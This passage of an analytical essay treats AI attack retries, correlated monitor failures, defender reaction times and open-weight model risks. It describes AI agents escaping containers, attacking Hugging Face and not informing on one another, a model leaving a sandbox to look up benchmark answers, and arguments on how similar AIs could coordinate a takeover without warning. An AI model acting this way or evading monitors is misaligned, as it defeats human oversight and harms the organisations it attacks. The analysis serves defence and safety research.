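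These figures describe averages, but an attacker needs only one good attempt. They matter more for an AI's judgement of its own strength. About 91% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all copies of a model. With about that much shared error, titotal's thousand AIs gave no early warning 14% of the time. However, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models and did not ask them when they would be ready to take over the world.

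### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They could not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often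 than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately can make the same mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were hard or ambiguous.

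Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, so correlation between failures reduced the potential benefit of voting by about a third.

Developers who use several AI models to watch for misbehaviour similarly rely on the models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.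 An attack that gets past one monitor may therefore get past the others too.

### When one detection covers every copy

Similarity among the attackers helps a defender that has to block every attempt, but hurts one that needs only a single alarm. Suppose a monitor recognises half of all possible methods of attack, and a hundred copies each make one attempt. If every copy uses the same method, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching all of them and a 50% chance of catching none. If every copy uses a different method, the monitor catches about fifty and misses the rest, so an alarm is almost certain but there is almost no chance of blocking every attempt.

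A defender also learns more from one alarm when the copies are alike. In the Beta example, a randomly chosen copy misbehaves 1% of the time. But if one copy misbehaves in some situation, the chance that a second copy would do so in the same situation is about 50%, compared with 1% if the copies behaved independently. A developer that catches one copy therefore has good reason to suspect the rest. Since it controls the weights, it can withdraw every copy at once, as OpenAI eventually did after the July attack.

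By withdrawing a model, a developer can bring h, the chance in the earlier formula that a detection ends the campaign, close to 1. But withdrawal also takes the model away from every customer, so the company has a strong incentive to treat the incident as a quirk of one copy. Sometimes it will be right, because copies work on different tasks with different instructions. A few of the agents in July refused to join in.

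Copies can also coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work. If a hundred copies each guess once at random from a hundred possible passwords, at least one finds the right password 63% of the time. If they divide the list between them, one of them always finds it, provided the right password is on the list. The July agents went partway towards this by pooling their findings. A group that shares its findings can do better than the same number of independent attempts.

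### Why similar AIs might give no warning

Some alignment researchers think there will be no warning before an AI takeover because future AIs will be so similar to one another. They expect this similarity because training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one will deploy many copies instead of training a new model for each purpose. They expect most other organisations to buy access to the same model, and those that build their own to copy methods that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. They also expect companies to use their AIs to help build the next ones, which may inherit whatever goals the earlier AIs had.

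On this view, either nearly all AIs will be safe or nearly all will be hostile, probably with no mixture of the two. If they are hostile, they can cooperate easily and wait for the best moment. The usual reasons for an AI to attack too early are that a rival might move first or that its developer might replace it. An AI whose rivals and successors share its goals loses little in either case. When the hostile AIs do act, they act together, and people may have no way to recover.

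Critics of this argument say that AIs built by the same methods may still end up with different goals, because companies train them for different jobs. Defenders reply that a sufficiently general model needs such training only to learn which job it has, and that this is unlikely to change its goals. Critics also say that similarity does not guarantee cooperation. Humans resemble one another closely and still fight, and even identical copies could come into conflict if each cared most about its own survival.

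Contrary to another objection, AIs could progress gradually from being unable to deceive anyone to carrying out a flawless joint plan without getting caught in a clumsy attempt along the way. If they learn to hide their intentions and judge their own strength before they become strong enough to win, their first serious attempt could succeed. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny don't need a sudden leap in ability to keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them.

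The dispute is partly about what counts as a warning. The mutiny argument is strongest for attempts to take over the world, where failure would be disastrous for the AI. It is weaker for smaller deceptions that bring an immediate gain, such as embezzling a company's money. Researchers might also catch a deceptive model in a laboratory before deployment. Such cases could convince experts, but they may not frighten governments as much as a failed takeover would.

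The behaviour of OpenAI's agents supports only half of the argument. They cooperated and did not inform on one another, but they did not wait for a good moment. Although they were similar, they crashed the system they depended on because they made little effort to stay quiet.

### First critical tries

Retries matter to developers as well as to the attacker. Writers on AI safety speak of a "first critical try", often meaning the first time people run an AI that could take over the world if it chose to. If the developers have misjudged its motives, they cannot try again.

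The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea of having only one chance to get alignment right in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. The danger depends on how likely a mistake is. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but poison is very unlikely. Developers can also learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. And people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised under safer conditions. Such practice may not work, however, on an AI that behaves well only until it can take over successfully.

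Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AIs have to act and whether they have to cooperate.

| Kind of advantage | What it would take for AIs to win | What this means for retries |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | One well-timed attempt is enough, so people must rely on the agent never making it |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to try together | One informer or one clumsy member can ruin the attempt for all |
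| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Attempts overlap, so people may not be able to stop one before the next begins |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a long period, without any agreement | People can respond between attempts, but each one they miss may leave them weaker |

Copies can belong in any of the rows, depending on their goals. Carlsmith roughly counts them as a single agent if they come from the same line of models and work towards the same outcome in the world. A thousand copies with a shared aim could then hold a unilateral advantage. If each copy cares about what happens to itself, they are separate agents and would have to bargain with each other.

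Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI, so that none gains a unilateral advantage. But that may require other AIs, for example to defend computer networks against an AI hacker or to supervise an AI whose work people can't follow. If those AIs joined forces with the one they restrain, they might be able to take over. Limiting private communication between AIs would make this harder, as would defences that don't depend on AI agents.

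Many AIs could bid for power at about the same time even if they cannot communicate. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to try, either because they hope to share in its success or because they expect a crackdown if it fails.

Under the mixture model, shared weights could make simultaneous bids for power much more likely. Suppose a takeover needs ten agents to seek power in the same week, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is one in a hundred billion billion. If their common p follows the Beta distribution from the earlier example, the chance is about one in a thousand. If all ten always decide alike, even without communicating, it is one in a hundred.

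Over a longer period, attempts that are further apart can still add up, but people also have more time to repair the damage. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and spreading through server farms in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then, but if it comes only a few days later, they have to deal with both at once.

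## How many attempts fit in before humans react

Clymer and colleagues' "one and done" rule works as intended only if the developer can withdraw its AI systems before the next attempt. People first have to notice an attempt, understand it and agree on a response, and an AI agent can keep trying until they do.

### Effective retries

Let T be the defender's reaction time, from the first attempt that leaves a noticeable trace until the defender has stopped all further attempts. Let τ be the time one attempt takes, and k the number of attempts the attacker runs in parallel. The attacker's *effective retries* are the attempts that fit into the reaction time:

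effective retries = (T/τ) × k

If an attempt takes five minutes, one agent can make 12 attempts in an hour and 2,016 in a week. The last column of the table assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 0.01% chance of success.

| Reaction time | Agents | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 100 | 1,200 | 11% |
| 1 week | 1 | 2,016 | 18% |
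| 1 week | 100 | 201,600 | Practically 100% |

Reacting within an hour instead of a week cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 168, which is as much as cutting the number of agents from 168 to one.

A slow reaction can undo the benefit of good detection. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection per attempt succeeds 9% of the time if the first detection stops it. If it can make 12 more attempts after that detection, its chance rises to 19%. With 2,016 more, it is almost certain to succeed.

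Parallel attempts are usually worth less than you'd expect from their number, because copies of one model tend to fail together. Agents that all start at once also can't learn from each other's mistakes, whereas one agent making twelve five-minute attempts in a row can use what it learns from the first in the other eleven.

The number of parallel attempts used to depend on how many skilled people an attacker could hire. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan expects the limit to become token throughput, the amount of text an attacker's models can process in a given time. An attacker could then run more attempts in parallel by paying for more computing.

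### Thirty targets at once

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

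Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against 30 targets. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but Claude worked on each target separately, so a failure at one did not delay the others. A few successes may be enough for spies who need access to only some valuable organisations.

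Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. The number of attempts that fit into ten days depends on what counts as an attempt. Breaking into an organisation takes many operations, so several operations per second does not mean several attempts per second. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. If every round took the full four hours and ten minutes, ten days would have been enough for about 57 rounds per target, or about 1,700 across all 30 targets. The real number was probably much lower, because the group was losing accounts throughout and its operators presumably did not work around the clock.

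The human reviews took up little of the attackers' time, but they would take up a larger share if the AI were faster. If Claude had needed 24 minutes instead of four hours, each round with a ten-minute review would have taken 34 minutes instead of 250, so making the AI ten times as fast would make the attack only about seven times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the attack only 25 times as fast.

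The group needed the reviews because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. That was a limitation of the AI models of 2025. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ten months later had no human operator approving their steps.

Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it may not have stopped the spying. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some targets. For those targets, the reaction time that mattered was how long it took them to remove the intruders, which Anthropic does not report.

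### The weekend of 11 July

The timings of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are known much more precisely. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents first got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal secret information at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They needed another 11 and a half hours to get a server to run their own commands. They then gained administrative access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

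noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack down by day. They peaked at 7,677 on the Saturday, or one action every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents had greatly increased "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

Lorica's *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (2026) argues that security teams should plan for attackers who lose little by failing. The figure in the title counts actions, and it overstates the number of attempts because an action may be a single command. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) sorts the actions into about 6,280 groups, which may be closer to the number of attempts. That would still be about one attempt a minute for four and a half days.

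The people responding were much slower. The last column of the table shows how many five-minute attempts a single agent could have made during each delay.

| Response | Time taken | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finally begins stopping its agents, after staff first saw them online in May | Almost eight weeks | About 15,600 |
| OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face, after their first command there | More than eight days | About 2,400 |
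| Hugging Face shuts the agents out, after the first leak of secrets | 2.4 days | About 690 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs, after the alert of 19 July | 5.5 hours | 67 |
| OpenAI's rules since August: staff receive an alert and pause the activity unless it is a false alarm | Up to an hour | 12 |

OpenAI took eight days to connect the agents with the attack, at least fifteen times as long as the agents took to get from one server to several groups of servers.

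On 19 July, responders began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. In that time, agents used stolen credentials to read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. At 15:59 they broke out of their container, a sealed-off part of a server, and took over the server. They created a new administrator account at 16:48, and at 17:34 one of them solved its test task by the intended kind of attack.

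The one-hour limit in the last row is the sum of two targets, 30 minutes to notify staff after a monitor flags something and another 30 to reach a decision. With 700 agents, as in the July attack, an AI could still make 8,400 five-minute attempts in that hour, though many would fail for the same reasons.

AI helped the defenders too. Hugging Face first noticed the attack through an AI system that sorts real threats from routine security alerts. Its AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to switch to a model it could run itself.

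Even this quick analysis did not reveal whose agents they were, which the two companies learned only by comparing notes on 20 July.

The reconstruction also missed some of what the agents left behind. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that researchers recovered from chains of shortened web links. Hugging Face said it already knew of the code and had cancelled the keys in it. But it had not known about this set of links, which had been public for over two months.

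### When both sides get faster

Lohn's 2026 model shows that if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, some things change and others stay the same. In the model's delay strategy, the outcome of a single attack depends on λτ, the detection rate multiplied by the time each defence holds the attacker up. If an attempt means getting past one defence, and the defender removes an attacker as soon as it detects one, then a single agent gets 1/(λτ) effective retries.

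If detection takes a day on average and each defence holds the attacker up for a day, then λτ is 1, and the attacker gets past five defences unseen with probability e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If AI makes both sides 24 times as fast, both times fall to an hour. λ is then 24 times as large and τ is 1/24 as large, so λτ is still 1 and the chance is still 0.7%.

But the attacker can start again sooner. In the slow version, an attack lasts about a day on average before the defender ends it. An attacker that returns immediately can make about 30 attacks in a month, with an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. In the fast version it can make 720, and the chance rises to 99%. Speeding up both sides equally therefore helps an attacker that the defender can't keep out permanently.

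Lohn points out that a few extra defences can make up for this. If both sides become s times as fast, the defender needs ln(s)/(λτ) more defences to keep the overall risk the same. A 24-fold speed-up requires 3.2 more, so a defender with eight defences instead of five would be back to a risk of about 21% per month. Even a millionfold speed-up would require only 14 more, provided the defences don't share a flaw.

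An unequal speed-up is far more dangerous. If only the attacker becomes 24 times as fast, its chance of getting past the original five defences in a single attack rises from 0.7% to 81%.

Attackers have become faster. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research and incident-response team, analysed more than 750 major incidents for its 2026 report. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the quickest attacks now reach data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier. A defender that takes an hour to respond would catch such an attack only 12 minutes before the theft.

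Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* puts the average time from break-in to data theft at nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024. The company links the drop to AI, but AI is probably only part of the reason, because much of the drop came before AI agents could carry out most of an attack by themselves.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case where AI's role is clearer. A human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while agents searched the victim's code for passwords, took over its administrator accounts and stole the keys to its cloud services. The agents finished in less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. A company that takes a day to respond would have stopped human teams early on but would have been too late to stop the agents.

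In an interview that Unit 42 published after its February report, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, said that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences.

### Steps that speed cannot shorten

Some attempts take a long time no matter how fast the attacker works. Lohn gives examples from computer attacks. A deceptive email works only once somebody falls for it, stolen files travel no faster than the network allows, and encrypting a disk takes an AI as long as it takes a person. Many of these steps were already automatic before AI agents existed, so there is little left to speed up.

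Bids for political power contain many more such steps. If an attacker has to wait three weeks for special equipment, a defender that reacts within one week has time to intervene. Someone who wants to win office has to wait for the next election, and running more copies of an AI does not bring it forward. Hitler needed more than nine years after his failed coup to become chancellor. The 2025 coup attempt in Benin collapsed within about a day, which left no time for a second one. A thousand agents could still prepare many such attempts at once, but each would need its own recruits or deliveries, which other people might notice.

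Attackers also slow down on purpose. The formula for effective retries treats the reaction time as fixed, but a fast attacker is usually easier to notice. An agent that makes an attempt every five minutes and gets caught after an hour has made 12 attempts. One that makes a single attempt a day without triggering an alarm makes 365 in a year. Requiring people to respond to alarms within an hour does nothing against the slower agent, because no alarm goes off. In July, OpenAI's agents made little use of this tactic.

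Defenders can also slow attackers down. An agent that tries ten passwords a second makes 36,000 guesses an hour. If the account locks for 15 minutes after every five wrong guesses, the agent gets about 20. This limits how fast the agent can guess on each account but not how many accounts it can try in parallel, so an agent that tries a thousand accounts at once still gets about 20,000 guesses an hour.

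Requiring human approval for a step can stop even a fast attacker there. In the ransomware case, the agents tried to plant hidden ways back in by changing the files that configure the company's cloud systems. Unit 42 reports that a rule protecting those files from unapproved changes stopped them. It also recommends limiting how often anyone can use a company's AI models, because the attacker used the victim's own models to continue the attack.

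Approvals and limits slow down honest users too. A company that wants its own agents to work quickly will be reluctant to make them wait for a person. If it requires hundreds of approvals a day, its staff may stop reading the requests carefully.

### Defence without waiting for people

The other way to shorten the reaction time is to automate the response. Unit 42 advises companies to prepare automatic responses that cancel passwords, end login sessions, halt software updates and isolate cloud accounts all at once. Doing this step by step gives an agent time to move to an account that still works. In the ransomware case, the agents had set up several separate ways to stay in the network.

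False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in ten thousand. The monitor would raise 100 false alarms a day. If each one automatically stopped a day's work, the company would soon switch the monitor off or make it less sensitive. If a person spent half an hour checking each alarm, that would take 50 hours of work a day. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately, to shut down the company's systems or wear out its staff.

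A company can accept more false alarms where a mistaken stop does little harm. Stopping a test run wastes some computing time, but cutting off a hospital's computers could harm patients. AI developers are therefore better placed than most to let software act before people do. In its August report, OpenAI said it was building a system that would alert a person, then end the test automatically if nobody responded within a short time.

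## Open-weight models and attempts that nobody can stop

An alarm is useful only to someone who can act on it. A website's owner can act on an alarm about password guessing, because every guess passes through the site's login page. Abernathy, Lang and McMillan quote an earlier edition of SP 800-63B, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which allowed at most 100 failed attempts in a row on one account. The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), still requires sites to limit failed attempts. With a limit in place, NIST sees little benefit in very long lists of forbidden passwords, because a site mainly needs to forbid those an attacker would try before the account locks.

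A thief who has copied the site's password file doesn't need the login page. The file normally holds each password in a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. The thief scrambles guesses on a private computer and compares the results with the file. Nobody sees the wrong guesses, so they don't lock the account.

Suppose a user's password is equally likely to be any of a million common ones. Someone who gets 100 tries on the website has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. A thief who has the file of scrambled passwords and can test a thousand guesses a second is certain to find it within 17 minutes. If the site had chosen a slower way of scrambling before the theft, so that each guess took a tenth of a second, the search could take up to 28 hours. After the theft, the site can only make its users change their passwords, which the edition that Abernathy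 and colleagues quote requires when there is evidence of a compromise.

A *hosted* model, which runs on computers its developer controls, is like the login page, while an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, is like the copied file. The open-weight model is worse in one respect, because a site can make a stolen file useless by changing the passwords, but a developer can do nothing similar to weights that people have already downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* which says that there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

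### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model has five main ways to respond if someone uses it to attack other people's computers. Releasing the model's weights publicly removes or weakens all of them.

| Response | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The developer can record requests and answers | The developer sees nothing |
| Refuse | Filters block some requests, and the model declines others | Users need not run the filters and can alter the model |
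| Ban | The developer closes the user's account | Users don't need an account |
| Patch | The developer can update the model for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off, as OpenAI did after the July attack | The developer can take down its own download page, but other people keep their copies |

Losing the log may matter most, because the other four responses depend on knowing what went wrong. If the developer never sees the failed attempts, the attacker can learn from them but the developer can't.

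Retries still cost some money, because someone has to pay for the computers. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just holding them would take at least 18 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many users will rent such chips from a cloud company, which could close their accounts if it learned of the misuse. But an attacker with its own hardware can run the model offline, where nobody else can monitor it.

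### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. The company had found that its models got steadily better at hacking with further training, although it had not set out to teach them this. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed the skill partly to security material in the general training data and partly to security tasks that the model practised in a later stage of training. Before the release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

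Moonshot measured the effect of the removal by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still solved far more of the tasks than K3.

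Nobody can impose the limit of three attempts on a person who has the weights. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time per attempt. It would solve 89% of the tasks within four attempts and 94% within five, so two extra attempts would more than make up for the missing data. If the model can't do the 19% of tasks it failed to solve in three attempts, extra attempts would add nothing. The actual gain is probably somewhere between these two cases, as it was for the models that Brown and colleagues tested with thousands of attempts.

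Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a sensible test of whether the release creates a new ability, but it ignores the difference between using a model through an account and having a copy of its weights. The developer of a closed model can ban a user who misuses it, so an open model with slightly less skill and no limit on attempts could be more useful to an attacker. The standard also becomes looser over time, because each stronger closed model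 raises the level of skill that Moonshot would consider safe to release.

Constantin adds that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July, but OpenAI could restrict access to their weights. K3's weights were already public by August, so Moonshot could not withdraw the model, though it could fix the next version.

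### Whether filtered knowledge stays out

A developer that can't intervene after releasing a model has to build in protection beforehand, like the site that chose a slow way of scrambling passwords. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, because someone with the weights can retrain it. It usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and only makes the model less likely to use it. O'Brien and colleagues report that most earlier safeguards of this kind failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, and often much sooner.

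Researchers tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about topics related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version of the filter a small AI model then checked some of them. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

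O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million *tokens* (words and pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the study withstood. Retraining on harmless text, which companies often do to adapt a model to their own work, undid the other safeguards but not the filtering.

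A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could often find the information without the model. A second type of safeguard made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood an attacker who used several methods together.

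*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found filtering much easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to become as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. They then tried a stronger method, adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. The model lost little of its general ability, and undoing the method took about 2.1 million tokens, some 20 times as many as undoing filtering. For the smallest model, it took only three times as many.

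The two studies' results differ so much partly because they measured different things. Predicting medical text requires familiarity with its vocabulary and style, which a model may pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specialised questions. The topics, filters and models also differed. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model in the *DETER* study was trained on. A method can multiply the cost of retraining by 20 and still leave it affordable.

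Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers later retrained the model and improved some of its risky abilities. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so the retrained model can't be compared with one.

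The more encouraging results probably don't apply to K3.1 Pro. It has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and it was built on an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. A model trained without any text about a particular virus lacks facts that it can't easily work out, but a model that programs well can work out a lot about how programs fail. This would explain why removing the security data reduced K3.1 Pro's skill so little.

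### Attempts on the model and attempts on the target

Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's defences but leaves the target's in place. Someone with downloaded weights can ask the same question ten thousand times, alter the model and ask again. They can also search for flaws in any program they have a copy of, or rehearse on a private replica of a target, without their failures alerting anyone. But to steal from a bank, they have to connect to the bank's computers, where the bank can lock accounts, raise alarms and call the police. An attack on a power grid may trip a safety system that engineers then inspect, and an army can respond to an attack with force.

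Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the developer catches 5% of attempts, the target catches another 5%, and any detection ends the campaign. By the earlier formula, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows how that chance changes when the developer can no longer detect any attempts.

| Situation after the release | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
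| The target still catches 5% of attempts, and each detection ends the campaign | 17% |
| As above, but private practice has raised the chance of success per attempt to 5% | 50% |
| The chance per attempt is still 1%, but only one detection in ten ends the campaign | 67% |
| The target notices nothing | Practically 100% |

Releasing a model's weights therefore does the most harm to targets that relied on the developer to notice attacks. A large bank has a security team watching its network at all hours, but a small clinic may have nobody. Practicing in private also helps an attacker most when it can get an exact copy of its target, as it can with common software. It can't get an exact copy of an army's chain of command or a bank's fraud department.

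The third row of the table is probably the most realistic for computer attacks. A target that detects an intruder can throw it out, but it can't take away the intruder's model. In July, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them for good. If the agents had run on downloaded weights in an unknown place, Hugging Face might have had no company to contact, and only the police or a cloud provider could have stopped the next attempt.

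The same applies to an AI that seeks power for itself. Clymer and colleagues' "one and done" rule works only if the developer can withdraw every copy. Catching one hostile copy of an open-weight model would be a good reason to distrust the rest, but no single organisation could shut them all down. Each copy would still need someone to supply it with computers, and would face the same banks, engineers and armies as any other attacker.

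### When the defenders needed the weights

The July attack is also one of the best arguments for open-weight models. After hosted models refused to analyse the attack, Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI's agents were running without the usual filters, so the rules against misuse constrained only the defenders.

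Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials and other evidence never had to leave Hugging Face's own systems, as Milner and Weinberger point out in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Milner and Weinberger agree, but do not think the incident proves that open models are better in general. A hosted model would have worked too if its developer had known that the request came from a genuine defender.

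Developers could set up special access for defenders in advance, but they would have to check who was asking, since an attacker can also claim to be a security researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for filtered models, in which a company keeps the missing knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. Under either arrangement, the developer could still log use and ban users. But defenders would depend on a company's approval in the middle of an attack, and a small organisation that had never applied would have no access.

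Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Unlimited private retries also help defenders, who can search their own code as often as they like without anyone's permission. The benefit depends on whether someone fixes the flaws they find.

Releasing a model's weights makes it impossible to stop every attacker, but it can also make it harder for any one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If only one company had a highly capable model, a person who controlled the company, or the model itself, would face much weaker opponents. Open weights spread that capability among possible opponents. They also let outside researchers study how models behave without asking the developer, which is why O'Brien and colleagues published their own models.

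### A lead of a few months

The effect of releasing an open model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the gap is four to seven months. At the start of 2025 it was six to ten months. The gap also varies by task. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). But K3 had been far behind the leading American models at hacking.

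The gap gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous new skill in January, an open model that anyone can use without supervision may not have a similar skill until some time between May and August. Until then, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws that the open one will look for. But the institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

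Developers of closed models may not be able to stop their models' skills from spreading to open-weight ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, K3, an open-weight model that nobody can monitor, has gained some of the skill of Fable, which Anthropic can monitor.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find security flaws. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. Even if the controls take effect, they will not stop a criminal who already has the weights of K3.1 Pro and runs them privately.

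## Planning and simulation in place of real attempts

Someone who runs an open-weight model in private can fail thousands of times against a copy of a program without alerting anyone. Even without a copy, an AI might avoid visible failures if it could work out in advance how its target would respond. It would test plans in its reasoning, discard those that failed and carry out only one that worked. Its first visible attempt could then be its best, with no earlier failures to warn people.

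### The case for thinking instead of trying

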